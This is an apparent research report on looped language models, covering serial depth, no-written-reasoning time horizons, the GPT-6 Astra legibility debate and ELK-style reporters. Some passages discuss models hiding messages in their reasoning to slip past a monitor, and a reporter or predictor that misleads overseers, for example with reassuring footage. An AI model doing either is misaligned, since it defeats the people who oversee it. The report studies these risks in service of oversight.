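Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but it doesn't measure how long the chain was on a given question. DiffusionGemma's depth of 608,016 assumes 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, so its depth in practice is about a third of that figure. Huginn's second training run is a more extreme case, because the extra iterations did nothing.

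The strict definition partly handles this. If 32 iterations compute the same function as one, the shallowest circuit for that function is only one iteration deep. But the published figures are based on the steps in the network as built, so they would include all 32 iterations.

A different approach is to estimate the depth from the model's behaviour. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, apply the readout after every block of layers and compare each prediction with the final one. They measure the difference as KL divergence. The prediction usually moves away from the final one for a while and then approaches it. They find the block where the difference is largest, and count the depth as the first block after it where the difference falls below a small threshold:

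d = the first block ℓ after the peak with KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) ≤ ε

Here p is the final prediction, q_ℓ is the prediction after block ℓ and ε is the threshold. Suppose a model has six blocks, the differences are 2.0, 3.1, 1.8, 0.9, 0.05 and 0, and the threshold is 0.1. The difference peaks at block 2 and first falls below the threshold at block 5, so the measured depth is 5. If the differences were 2.0, 3.1, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0, the measured depth would be 3, though the model would still have six blocks.

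Vegesna and Dahal, of Q Labs, want to build much deeper networks. They argue that many layers in current models contribute very little, so the number of layers overstates the depth. They raised the measured depth by adding layers partway through training and by feeding the output of an early block back in at later ones. A standard model needed 1.6 times as much training computation to match their result at 10²⁰ operations, which suggests that the measure tracks something useful. They project that this advantage will reach 3.1 times at 10²⁶ operations, a millionfold extrapolation.

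The measure also has the readout's weaknesses. A state can hold a fact before the readout shows it, as in the looped models trained on invented biographies. The measure would then overstate the depth, because it would record when the readout began to work and not when the information became available. It can also understate the depth, because a model might guess the right word early and use the remaining layers to check the guess without changing the prediction.

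Activation patching is a stronger test because it shows whether the model uses what a hidden state contains. But researchers have to design the experiments for each task and know which intermediate results to look for. These experiments can establish how one model solves one kind of problem, while a bound on depth applies to every question anyone might ask the model.

### Written steps and honest steps

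Counting each written token as a readable node assumes that people can understand what the model writes. The words may be clear and still not describe how the model reached its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable node shows one moment in the computation and not the procedure that produced it. If a diffusion model's draft changes from "the answer is 8" to "the answer is 7", a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

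The text could also carry a hidden code. In the locker example, the 16-layer model needs to pass its halfway result to the second pass, but it doesn't have to write "2". It could learn to write "B" instead, or an ordinary-looking word that stands for locker 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can in principle hide messages in text that no observer could detect. Current models seem much less capable. The same paper describes stress tests on tasks that models could solve only with written reasoning. Researchers looked for prompts that would let the models get past a monitor reading that reasoning, but the models struggled to do so.

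Another check is to reword a model's reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the model still does as well. If its performance falls, it may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. The results so far are mixed. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording can moderately harm a model's performance, for example by removing words that express doubt. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a base model on reasoning written by one of its stronger models and, separately, on paraphrases of that reasoning. Both worked about equally well, which suggests that most of the useful content was in the meaning.

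Serial depth helps determine when written reasoning has to carry real information. The 16-layer model can do four lookups in a single pass. On a question with four slips, it could work out the answer silently, so any steps it wrote before answering might be an explanation made up after it had found the answer. With eight slips and no shortcut, it can't reach locker 12 unless something it writes identifies locker 2.

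## How much can deployed models work out without writing?

Anyone can count the layers of a model with public weights, but companies keep the designs of their leading models secret. Outsiders can still test how much such a model can work out without writing its reasoning by asking it harder and harder questions, requiring immediate answers and seeing where it starts to fail.

### Tests that forbid written reasoning

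To compare tasks of different kinds, testers rate each one by how long it takes a skilled person. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A typical curve is

P(success) = σ(k · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the horizon, k sets how steeply success falls, and σ is the function used in the halting rules. With a horizon of 30 minutes and k = 1, a model solves 73% of 15-minute tasks, half of 30-minute tasks and 27% of hour-long ones.

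This is close to the working definition of knowledge with a budget of one forward pass, except that "reliably" now means half the time. The horizon measures how hard the questions are for people and gives only indirect evidence about how many steps the model chains together. A model with a 30-minute horizon need not do the equivalent of 30 minutes' thinking, because people work through a problem mostly one step at a time, while a model can do many steps in parallel or may have memorised a result that a person would have to derive.

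Testers also have to decide whether the model may write filler tokens before it answers. Filler tokens give the model room for more parallel computation, so scores with and without them aren't directly comparable.

Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking a model's ability without written reasoning as well as its serial depth, because only a test on the finished model shows how it uses that depth.

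### Half an hour of competition mathematics

The largest reported jump came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On competition mathematics without written reasoning, AISI put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. Astra's horizon is about 8.6 times as long, or just over three doublings in two months.

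AISI warned that test problems or their solutions might have appeared in Astra's training data, which could have inflated the estimate. It also had limited time for testing. Such contamination is a particular problem when the model can't write, because it can recall a memorised answer without working through the problem, however long that would take a person.

The curve above, with k = 1, gives a rough estimate of the effect of contamination. If Astra had memorised a tenth of the answers, its measured horizon of 30.9 minutes would correspond to a true horizon of about 26 minutes. If it had memorised a quarter, the true horizon would be about 19 minutes. Memorisation could account for the whole jump from 3.6 minutes only if Astra had memorised nearly half the answers. Contamination would matter more if the curve were shallower than assumed, but modest contamination would still leave most of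 the jump in place.

A second estimate comes from *Think Fast*, a suite of 37 benchmarks for models that answer without reasoning first. In 31 of them, the model answers in a single forward pass, and the other six are generation tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the suite, reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, reached that level on four.

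Scores this high make the horizon harder to estimate. When a model gets nearly everything right, the test shows only that the horizon lies beyond the tasks tested, and the results include little of the drop in accuracy needed to fit the curve. The team therefore gives a wide range, 8 minutes to an hour, and thinks 15 to 40 minutes most likely. This agrees with AISI's figure although the suite covers much more than mathematics, so a few leaked competition problems are less likely to explain the result. Even the bottom of the range is more than twice AISI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two numbers come from different tests.

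Astra also arrived well ahead of the team's forecast. They had used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

According to the post, Astra did much better on tasks that need serial reasoning, including look-ups that chain several facts (as in the locker puzzle), the ARC-AGI grids, and the Sally-Anne test, which asks what someone with a false belief will do. A model with more layers in series would show this pattern, but so might a model of the same depth that had learned to fit more steps into each layer. Sesodia and colleagues saw something like the second case when their looped model with the larger block made several hops per iteration.

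### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra's design

Two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the most direct reply. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and promised more details of the architecture later.

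Pachocki didn't say in his statement that Astra loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, notes that the statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He still considers looping highly likely, because of the report and because the technique has worked well in published research.

Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This comes closer to a confirmation because it implies that Astra loops, but it is a journalist's paraphrase and not a technical disclosure. The system card's section on data and training doesn't describe the architecture.

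| Question | What OpenAI had said publicly around the launch |
|---|---|
| Does Astra repeat layers? | No formal confirmation, though its researchers reportedly said that they had limited looping |
| How deep is the computation? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, whose layer count OpenAI never published |
| How many iterations does it run? | No figure |
| Does the number of iterations vary with the question? | No statement |
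| Does a hidden state return as input to the next forward pass? | No direct statement, but the depth claim seems to exclude it |

The last row follows because such feedback would add a full pass of unreadable depth with every token. If Pachocki was measuring the longest unreadable path, as Sheffield and colleagues think he was, a few hundred tokens would take Astra far beyond twice GPT-4's depth.

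The depth claim doesn't determine the number of iterations. The blog Astral Codex Ten supposes, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 120 layers. Astra could then run up to 240 layers in series. If it had 100 distinct layers and repeated all of them, it could run them only twice. If it repeated only a block of 20, the other 80 would run once and the block could run eight times. If Astra used an adaptive halting rule, it would also be unclear whether Pachocki's figure describes the maximum depth or a typical one.

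A factor of two is also unremarkable. At the rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate for ordinary scaling, depth would have almost exactly doubled in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, even without a loop.

OpenAI's defence, as Astral Codex Ten reconstructs it, is that looping through layers is no more worrying than running the same number of ordinary layers, so an overseer should care about the total number of layers run, not how the developer reached it. This argument seems right for a single model.

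Many of the critics worry about what comes next, because a developer can lengthen a loop without adding layers. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase looping later, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*. Several experts told Kahn they feared that Astra would make the technique normal and that other companies would take it further.

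Other developers do publish these details. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released with public weights in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, which makes 44 layers in series. Raschka reports that its developers found a third pass slightly better but not worth the extra computation. The number of passes is the same for every question, and anyone can download the model to check it.

### Why the written reasoning reveals less

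OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about what the model is doing than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, mostly because it is shorter and less informative. People disagree about whether looping is the cause.

Pachocki agrees that written reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He explains that stronger models can complete complex tasks with fewer written tokens, or none, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Mô hình AI mới của OpenAI khiến chuyên gia an ninh lo ngại*. He also said at the launch briefing that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

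Raschka makes a similar argument using OpenAI's previous generation of models. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet hardly anyone calls Sol less interpretable. He argues that a more capable model needs fewer tokens because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He also thinks better training methods and data, rather than the loop, account for most of Astra's improvement.

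The comparison between Luna and Sol is good evidence that models can write less without a change of architecture. It is weaker evidence about what the remaining text reveals, because Raschka compares only length, and two 500-token solutions could contain very different amounts of the model's actual reasoning.

The case for blaming the architecture rests mainly on how looping works. Extra layers between tokens let a model do more before it has to write, so some steps that used to appear in the text can stay in the hidden states. Kahn says recurrent depth leaves part of the reasoning unexpressed in ordinary language. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if The Information was right, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, called the decision "potentially reckless". But neither offered measurements showing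 that looping caused the change in Astra, and Shlegeris said it was unclear how much harder Astra was to monitor than earlier models.

The two explanations also overlap. A model writes less when it can do more in each forward pass, and it could gain that ability from a loop, from more ordinary layers, or from training that makes better use of the layers it has. The longer horizon AISI found for Astra shows that the model does more per pass, but not which of these is the reason.

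OpenAI could learn the most by training two models on the same data with the same total computation, one with a loop and one with ordinary layers, and comparing their horizons and their written reasoning. A recent scaling study, *SMELT*, makes nearly this comparison. Raschka reports that it matched looped and ordinary models for computation, number of parameters and memory, in models of up to 54 billion parameters. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. This useful but small reduction supports Raschka's doubt that looping explains Astra's performance. The study measured only prediction error, so it doesn't show whether looped models write less revealing reasoning.

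Some full-bandwidth transformers, which send a hidden state back alongside each token, wrote shorter solutions. This hints in the other direction, but Raschka points out that the researchers didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would shorten the solutions too. They also didn't establish whether the shorter text was a less faithful account of the reasoning.

Running Astra with fewer iterations would be an easier test to run, but the result would be hard to interpret. Ouro did badly after one loop because it had learned to spread its computation over four, so a sharp drop in Astra's score wouldn't prove that looping had produced the ability. The test would work better on a model trained, like Huginn, to give usable answers at many depths.

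Outsiders could compare models from different companies. If ordinary models as capable as Astra also had horizons of around 30 minutes and their written reasoning revealed as little, there would be little reason to think the loop is the cause. If Astra did much better than models of similar general ability, especially on tasks with long chains of steps, the loop would be a more likely cause.

OpenAI could also publish how Astra's depth compares with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, but the change in written reasoning happened between Sol and Astra. If Sol and Astra have the same depth, extra depth can't explain that change, but if Astra is twice as deep, it remains a serious candidate.

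### GPT-6.2 Astra and other laboratories

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers new versions of Astra and Sol. In its summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-6 Astra.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also reports that the new models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. On GDPval v2, its internal test of long professional projects, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and used 22% fewer output tokens. Pachocki's explanation predicts this, but so does an architectural one if OpenAI increased the model's depth between the two versions.

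According to Mynet, The Information reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed recurrent depth. The report doesn't show that either company's released models use it.

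## When should a model with variable thinking time be said to know something?

OpenAI has not said how many iterations GPT-6 Astra runs, or whether the number changes from one question to the next. If it does change, "what Astra knows in one forward pass" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to treat the varying time. At least six definitions are possible. The model knows:

- One pass: what it answers in one forward pass at its normal settings.
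- Any depth: what it answers at some permitted number of iterations.
- Halting: what it answers when its own halting rule stops it.
- Settling: what it answers once further iterations no longer change the answer.
- Serial depth: what it answers within a stated number of serial steps, without writing.
- Record: nothing at any single budget. There is only a list of what is available at each budget and for each way of asking.

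All of these definitions require the model's answer to be reliably correct. Several closely resemble definitions in older theories of reasoners who need time to think. Those theories deal with logic programs, card players and people with patchy memories, so applying them to looped transformers is this report's inference, not a claim made in the original work.

### Two models, six verdicts

Suppose two looped models can each repeat a four-layer block up to 32 times. The drifting model always runs all 32 iterations. On one question, its readout gives the right answer from iteration 3 to iteration 9 and a wrong one from iteration 10 on. The early-stopping model has a learned halting rule, which stops it after iteration 2 with a wrong answer. Without the rule, it would reach the right answer at iteration 8 and keep it.

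| Definition | Drifting model | Early-stopping model |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Any depth | Knows | Knows |
| Halting | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Settling | Doesn't know | Knows |
| Serial depth, counting the block's layers | Knows at 12 to 36 layers, not at 40 or more | Knows at 32 layers or more |
| Record | Right at iterations 3 to 9, wrong after that | Wrong up to iteration 7, right from 8 |

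A good definition of knowing should pass four tests. It should give the same result for a loop and for its unrolled copy, which is an ordinary transformer with the block's layers written out once per iteration. It should not imply that the model knows every consequence of what it has stored. Its result should not change if the model reaches a right answer and later loses it. Finally, researchers should be able to measure whether a model meets the definition.

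| Definition | Same verdict on the copy? | No free consequences? | Stable if an answer is lost? | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | Yes, at a fixed setting | Yes | No | Easily |
| Any depth | No | Only with a cap | Yes, but it rewards luck | With control of the loop |
| Halting | Only if the copy has the same rule | Yes | No | Easily |
| Settling | No | No | Only after the loss | Approximately |
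| Serial depth | Yes | Yes | Only with a stopping rule fixed in advance | As an upper bound |
| Record | Yes, if it counts serial depth | Yes | Yes | At some cost |

### The loop and its copy

The unrolled copy of the drifting model has 128 layers and does exactly the same arithmetic as the loop, so any difference in what they know can't come from what they compute.

The any-depth definition fails this test because the loop has 32 permitted settings and the copy has none. The drifting model would count as knowing the answer and its copy would not, even though the copy's twelfth layer holds the same hidden state as the loop's third iteration. Testers could remove the difference by applying the readout after any layer of the copy, but then every ordinary transformer would count as knowing whatever its readout shows at any depth. Settling fails for a similar reason, because the copy has no further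 layers to run.

An unrolled network can include a halting rule. Ouro's released code, for example, runs all four loops at every position and then picks one state to read. A copy without the halting rule behaves differently, so a copy of the early-stopping model would run all 128 layers and get the answer right.

Serial depth is the natural unit for this test because it is the same for the loop and the copy, as it was for the four locker models. Elga and Rayo argue for the same kind of neutrality about mechanism in minds. An access table lists what information is available to someone in each situation. They say it leaves open which mechanism makes the information available, just as ordinary decision theory leaves open how a brain stores degrees of belief. But they define "accessible" as "immediately available" without saying how fast "immediately" is. For networks, serial depth can be used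 to specify that.

### Consequences for free

Logical omniscience can return if we say a model knows whatever it would answer after unlimited iterations. A loop that reliably follows one link per iteration would then know the end of every chain, however long. The any-depth definition has the same problem unless it caps the number of iterations. In practice loops do have limits, and the best model that Kohli and colleagues trained on chains of two or more facts reached chains of 24 facts. But that limit comes from the model's errors, not from the definition.

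A tempting compromise would let the model know whatever follows in one easy step from what it knows. In their later paper, Elga and Rayo show why this kind of rule spreads. Let q(A) be a person's confidence in sentence A, and suppose that q never gives a conclusion less confidence than the premise when the step between them is obvious. For a chain of obvious steps,

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if nobody could see at a glance that A₁ entails Aₙ. Any long proof has this form. A rule that respects every easy step therefore respects the hard theorem at the end as well.

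Their solution gives one person many rows of confidence values, each of which must be logically consistent only over the sentences the person is attending to. Another solution is to number the reasoning steps. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, 1990) does this with "step logics", in which every belief arrives at a particular step. If an agent holds α and "α implies β" at step i, it holds β at step i + 1 and not before. The paper's simplest agent derives only tautologies and receives its axioms a few at a time. It gets the formula p₀ → (p₀ → p₀) at step 3, although the formula is a tautology and a logically omniscient agent would have it from the start.

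Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis contrast this with the usual way of studying a logic, which is to look at what ends up in the "final tray" of theorems and ignore when each one got there. They argue that a real-time reasoner will in general have no final set of conclusions. This counts directly against the settling definition, which assumes there is one.

Iterations correspond only roughly to steps. At each step, their agent draws every conclusion that its rules permit from the previous step. A trained block computes whatever it learned in training, and the looped models that Sesodia and colleagues studied sometimes made one hop per iteration and sometimes two.

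### When a right answer goes missing

Under the any-depth definition, the drifting model still counts as knowing the answer however long it runs. But it can meet this definition by luck. On a question with four options, five independent random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time. Successive iterations are far from independent, but a model whose answer keeps changing still has a better chance of meeting this definition than one that sticks to a single guess.

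Halpern, Moses and Vardi met a purer form of the problem in 1994. Consider two programs, one that outputs "Yes" to every question and one that outputs "No". For any yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and an agent could run either, yet nobody would say that the agent has a way of telling the answer. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, conclude that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. They build this into the definition. An agent's state is a pair (A, ℓ), where A is the algorithm it is using at that moment and ℓ is the rest of its information, and

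the agent knows φ if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

The algorithm may also return "No", meaning that the agent doesn't know φ, or "?", meaning that the agent can't work out whether it does. Strictly, this defines belief, since A may be wrong. It defines knowledge if A is sound, meaning that its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. No language model meets that standard on open-ended questions, so a working definition can require only reliability.

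In a looped model, the algorithm A includes the number of iterations, or the rule that picks it. The drifting model uses a 32-iteration algorithm, so it doesn't know the answer. This is a good argument for the halting definition over the any-depth one, because a tester who picks iteration 3 after seeing the correct answer has supplied information that the model lacks. The same argument shows how to repair the serial-depth definition, whose verdict would otherwise change at 40 layers. A tester may read the answer early, but only by a rule that is fixed before the test and uses only the model's own states.

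Elga and Rayo consider a version of the any-depth idea for belief, on which someone believes p if p is accessible to them in at least one situation. David Lewis had tentatively accepted the counterpart for knowledge. They call the principle tempting but don't endorse it. One of their cases, which they use to show that simple descriptions of belief fail to predict what people do, is also evidence against the principle. A witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but helps a police artist to draw a fat, beardless face. The principle implies that she believes the man was bearded and also believes he was beardless. Calling her confused doesn't help much, because a second witness who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones is confused in the same way but behaves differently. Similarly, under the any-depth definition, the drifting model and a model that starts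 wrong and ends right both know the answer, though someone running 32 iterations should trust only the second.

Step logic treats losing a belief as normal. If an agent holds both β and "not β" at step 5, it registers the contradiction at step 6, and at step 7 it keeps neither belief unless something else supports it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis date the agent's conclusions about its own ignorance, so "I didn't know β at step 5" stays true after the agent learns β at step 9. An entry such as "right at iteration 3" stays true for the same reason. A contradiction probably isn't why the drifting model dropped its answer, and Ouro's loss of answers past the fourth loop looks more like a malfunction, but a dated entry is accurate in either case.

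### What a tester has to run

Testing a model against the one-pass or halting definition takes only a question and its answer, or several answers if the model draws its stopping time at random, as PonderNet does. Both definitions therefore suit closed models. Someone outside OpenAI can't choose how many iterations Astra runs, so they can't apply the any-depth definition to it.

Settling is hard to measure because a tester can only check a finite number of further iterations. The drifting model gives the same answer for seven iterations in a row, so a tester who waited for five would mistakenly conclude that it had settled on the right answer at iteration 7. Sharma and Vu found that predictions can also stop changing merely because the state has grown too long.

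The difficulty with serial depth is that published figures are upper bounds and depend on the counting rules, as the two bounds for the smallest Gemma 3 model show.

A record takes more work, because a tester who asks 1,000 questions in four ways, at six depths, with ten samples of each, needs 240,000 answers. If the readout works on the model's unfinished states, the tester could read all six depths during one long run, which would cut this to 40,000 runs. If it doesn't, as in the models that Massoli and colleagues trained with a loss on only the last loop, the record would need separate columns for the model's own readout and for a fitted lens.

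### What a record looks like

In the locker puzzle, where the right answer is 12, the drifting model's record might include these entries.

| Way of asking | 2 iterations (8 layers) | 4 iterations (16 layers) | 32 iterations (128 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which locker does the trail end at?" | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| "Does the trail end at locker 12?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A probe on the hidden state | 9 | 12 | 12 |

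This is an access table with a budget added. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two explanations for why people can't use all their information. It may be divided among different states of mind, or they may not have processed it yet. The table's rows deal with the division and its columns with the processing. In this invented case, by iteration 32 the model no longer gives the right answer in its direct reply, but the answer is still in its state.

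A record could grow into a list of every response to every prompt, which would explain nothing. Elga and Rayo discuss this worry about their own tables. They want to divide situations finely enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarsely enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. For a loop, that suggests testing at depths that double each time instead of at all 32, and using a few types of question instead of every wording. They leave open whether a person has one correct table or whether a table is a theoretical model to be judged by its usefulness.

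They also doubt that any simple rule turns a table into a list of beliefs. As a rough guide, they say that someone believes p if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that ordinary people would expect from a believer. By that standard, the early-stopping model doesn't know the answer if everyone uses it with its halting rule on. The drifting model is a borderline case, like the witness.

The analogy with people fails because a looped model may not retain what it works out. In the later paper, Elga and Rayo model thought as a change to the table. Their Dr Watson is deciding whether to pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence is true. He works through its parts, and each piece of logic he notices becomes available in every row, until he sees that the sentence is a contradiction and turns the bet down. Their model assumes perfect memory, so it can't represent forgetting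 an answer. A looped model that works something out over 8 iterations doesn't update its weights. Unless the result stays in the text or in the vectors saved for later tokens, the model will do no better at 2 iterations tomorrow than it did today.

### Usable information

A record can hold amounts of information as well as right and wrong answers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, starts from encrypted messages. In standard information theory, an intercepted message carries a lot of information about the enemy's plans even if nobody can break the code. Xu and colleagues measure what a limited reader can get out of it. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader is able to use, X the message and Y the thing to predict. Then

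I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves with X. If V includes every possible predictor, the formula gives the standard measure again.

This is why a loop can add usable information. The locker question and the memorised slips together determine the answer, so in the standard sense all 4 bits (one locker out of sixteen) are there before the first layer runs, and processing can't add more. But *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing data often increases its usable information, and that this breaks no law because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Iteration does the same to the question, much like partly decrypting a message.

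For a single question, one can compare the probability the readout gives the right answer with an even guess of 1 in 16. Suppose the right answer is locker 12, but after one iteration the looped model's readout gives "2" a probability of 0.97 and every other locker 0.002. The information about the right answer is then log₂(0.002 × 16), or about −5 bits. After the next iteration, the readout gives "12" a probability of 0.97, and the information rises to about +4 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that values for single cases can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better to ignore its input. Here the negative value comes from a correct intermediate step, so it shows that the answer isn't available yet and doesn't mean the model is going wrong.

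The measure Massoli and colleagues used for stored facts has the same form, with a uniform guess as the baseline. They didn't apply it to different ways of asking, but the formula allows it.

### What the model uses

Christiano and colleagues judge what a model knows more by what its computation relies on than by what it would answer after a given amount of thinking. In this sense, the predictor in the vault example knows about the tampering because its forecast of the footage depends on the tampering, even though the predictor may never have answered a question.

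This gives verdicts on the two looped models that no iteration budget alone would give. The early-stopping model hasn't worked out the answer after 2 iterations, so it isn't withholding knowledge, even if it could find the answer with 8. The drifting model's right answer at iteration 3 may simply have decayed, or later iterations may have used it to produce something else, much as a predictor that has worked out where the diamond went can go on to produce reassuring footage. The record is the same in both cases. An activation-patching experiment could tell them apart by replacing the answer held in the state at iteration 3 with a different locker and checking whether the final output changes systematically. If it does, the model was using the answer.

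It is hard to establish that a model uses a piece of information, and representing the information is not enough for the model to know it. After one iteration, the looped model's state represents locker 2, but the model doesn't believe the trail ends there. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the general problem of distinguishing a model's beliefs from its other representations. A loop makes this harder because it produces many intermediate states, most of which hold partial results.

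The use criterion also leaves out what a company would want to know before raising the early-stopping model's limit from 2 iterations to 8. Knowing that the model currently uses no hidden answer would not reassure the company much about the higher limit. The record covers this case and the use criterion covers the deceptive case, so a full account of what a model knows probably needs both.

### Is the budget just a convention?

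A critic could say that budgets make knowledge a matter of convention. The early-stopping model knows the answer if the definition allows 32 layers but not if it allows 8, and no natural fact determines which limit to use. Halpern and colleagues concede something like this about their framework. Their agents compute in rounds, and each algorithm has to finish within one round or be split across several states. Modellers choose the length of a round for convenience. Treating a forward pass as a round gives the one-pass definition, while treating an iteration as a round gives something close to step logic, which Halpern and colleagues describe as a special case of their theory.

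The convention only decides what counts as knowing, so the early-stopping model is still wrong at iteration 2. Everyday talk about knowledge also has time limits that usually go unstated. A contestant who remembers the capital of Mongolia ten minutes after the quiz didn't, in one sense, know it during the quiz, but may well have known it in another.

The objection has more force when someone stands to gain from the choice of budget. A developer could test its model only at a low setting and then report that the model doesn't know how to do something dangerous. In such cases, the budget should be the largest one that a user or the developer can set. Publishing results over the whole range would be better still, since readers could apply whatever limit matters to them.

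### Is working something out the same as knowing it?

Someone who can multiply doesn't know what 4,817 × 3,962 is before working it out, though they could do so in a minute or two. On this view, a model that needs 8 iterations to reach an answer finds it out rather than already knowing it.

Theorists disagree about this. Elga and Rayo doubt that a person who solves the "dreamt" puzzle gains any new information, though they acknowledge that others think so. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis don't count a conclusion as believed until the step at which the agent draws it. Halpern and colleagues distinguish implicit knowledge, which is whatever an agent's information guarantees, from explicit knowledge, which is what its algorithm outputs. In their example, a program keeps sending a message until it receives an acknowledgement. It may already have received something from a third machine that could only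 have been sent after the message arrived. Its designers would still say that it doesn't know the message arrived, because it only checks for the acknowledgement.

Recall takes serial steps too, as Huginn's scores on simple science questions showed, so it is hard to draw a sharp line between what a model knows and what it works out. If answers that needed several iterations didn't count as knowledge, we would have to say that the model doesn't know plain facts it learned in training.

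A test based on scaling might do better. A chain of lookups needs more iterations as it gets longer, while a stored fact has no chain to lengthen. If the number of iterations needed for an answer rises with the number of steps in the problem, the model is working the answer out. The experiment would have to hold the amount of stored material fixed, because Massoli and colleagues found that single facts also became readable later when the model had more people to remember. Even then, some cases will be mixed, such as a model that has memorised some two-step answers and computes others.

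The objection seems right about the word "knows". "Can work out within 32 layers" describes the early-stopping model better, and people can say that from the record. The distinction matters less for oversight than for epistemology, because a model that silently works out an answer in 32 layers can act on it without writing anything first, just as it could if it had stored the answer.

### What a reporter for a looped model has to see

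A reporter for a looped model could read either the last state alone or the state after every iteration. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give their training set-up as a short program in which the predictor compresses the situation into one vector, z, and predicts the footage from z alone. The reporter receives the question and z. The closest counterpart to z in a looped model is the last state.

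The last state holds nearly everything needed to explain the next token, because the closing layers read only that state and vectors saved from earlier positions. But if the model drifted away from the right answer, the last state may no longer hold that answer. In the small models that Sesodia and colleagues trained, a probe could find a node for only about two iterations after the walk had passed it. A reporter reading the last of 32 states would probably miss anything the model had worked out and dropped by iteration 10. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to ordinary transformers, looking for knowledge in their middle layers as well as in their output.

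Reading every iteration is possible but requires much more storage. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers per token, so 32 iterations produce 168,960. At two bytes each, a 1,000-token text takes about 338 megabytes, compared with about 11 for the last states alone. The larger problem may be reliability. A reporter with 32 states can find support for many answers, for the same reason that the any-depth definition rewards luck. It should therefore attach an iteration to each claim, as step logic does, and report that the state favoured locker 12 at iteration 4 and locker 5 at iteration 32.

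More access also doesn't make a reporter honest. Suppose developers reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, to discourage them from guessing what a human would think. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible given the footage, and describe that. Its answers then depend on the state, but the reporter hasn't translated anything in it. Where simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating. A looped model gives the reporter a new state on every iteration, and any of them can serve as a seed.

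### How much computing the reporter may do

A reporter with no limit on its computation can solve the locker puzzle from the question alone. In the terms Xu and colleagues use, V then includes every predictor, and usable information no longer distinguishes an answer that the model has reached from one that it hasn't. A reporter with no computation couldn't translate the model's state. Suppose again that one lookup takes four layers. A four-layer reporter can follow one slip, so when it names locker 12, the model's state might only have reached locker 5. A 16-layer reporter can follow four slips, so it could name locker 12 when the model's state has only reached locker 2.

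A small probe can also get ahead of the model by memorizing. The slips in the locker puzzle never change, so a probe trained on eight-slip questions can learn to name the final locker from a state that has only reached the middle. It has to learn only sixteen pairs, such as "halfway at 2, ends at 12", and would then seem to find the answer an iteration before the model does. Sesodia and colleagues avoided this by giving each prompt its own list of links. Where that isn't possible, testers can use Massoli and colleagues' control, which is to test the probe on facts it never saw in training.

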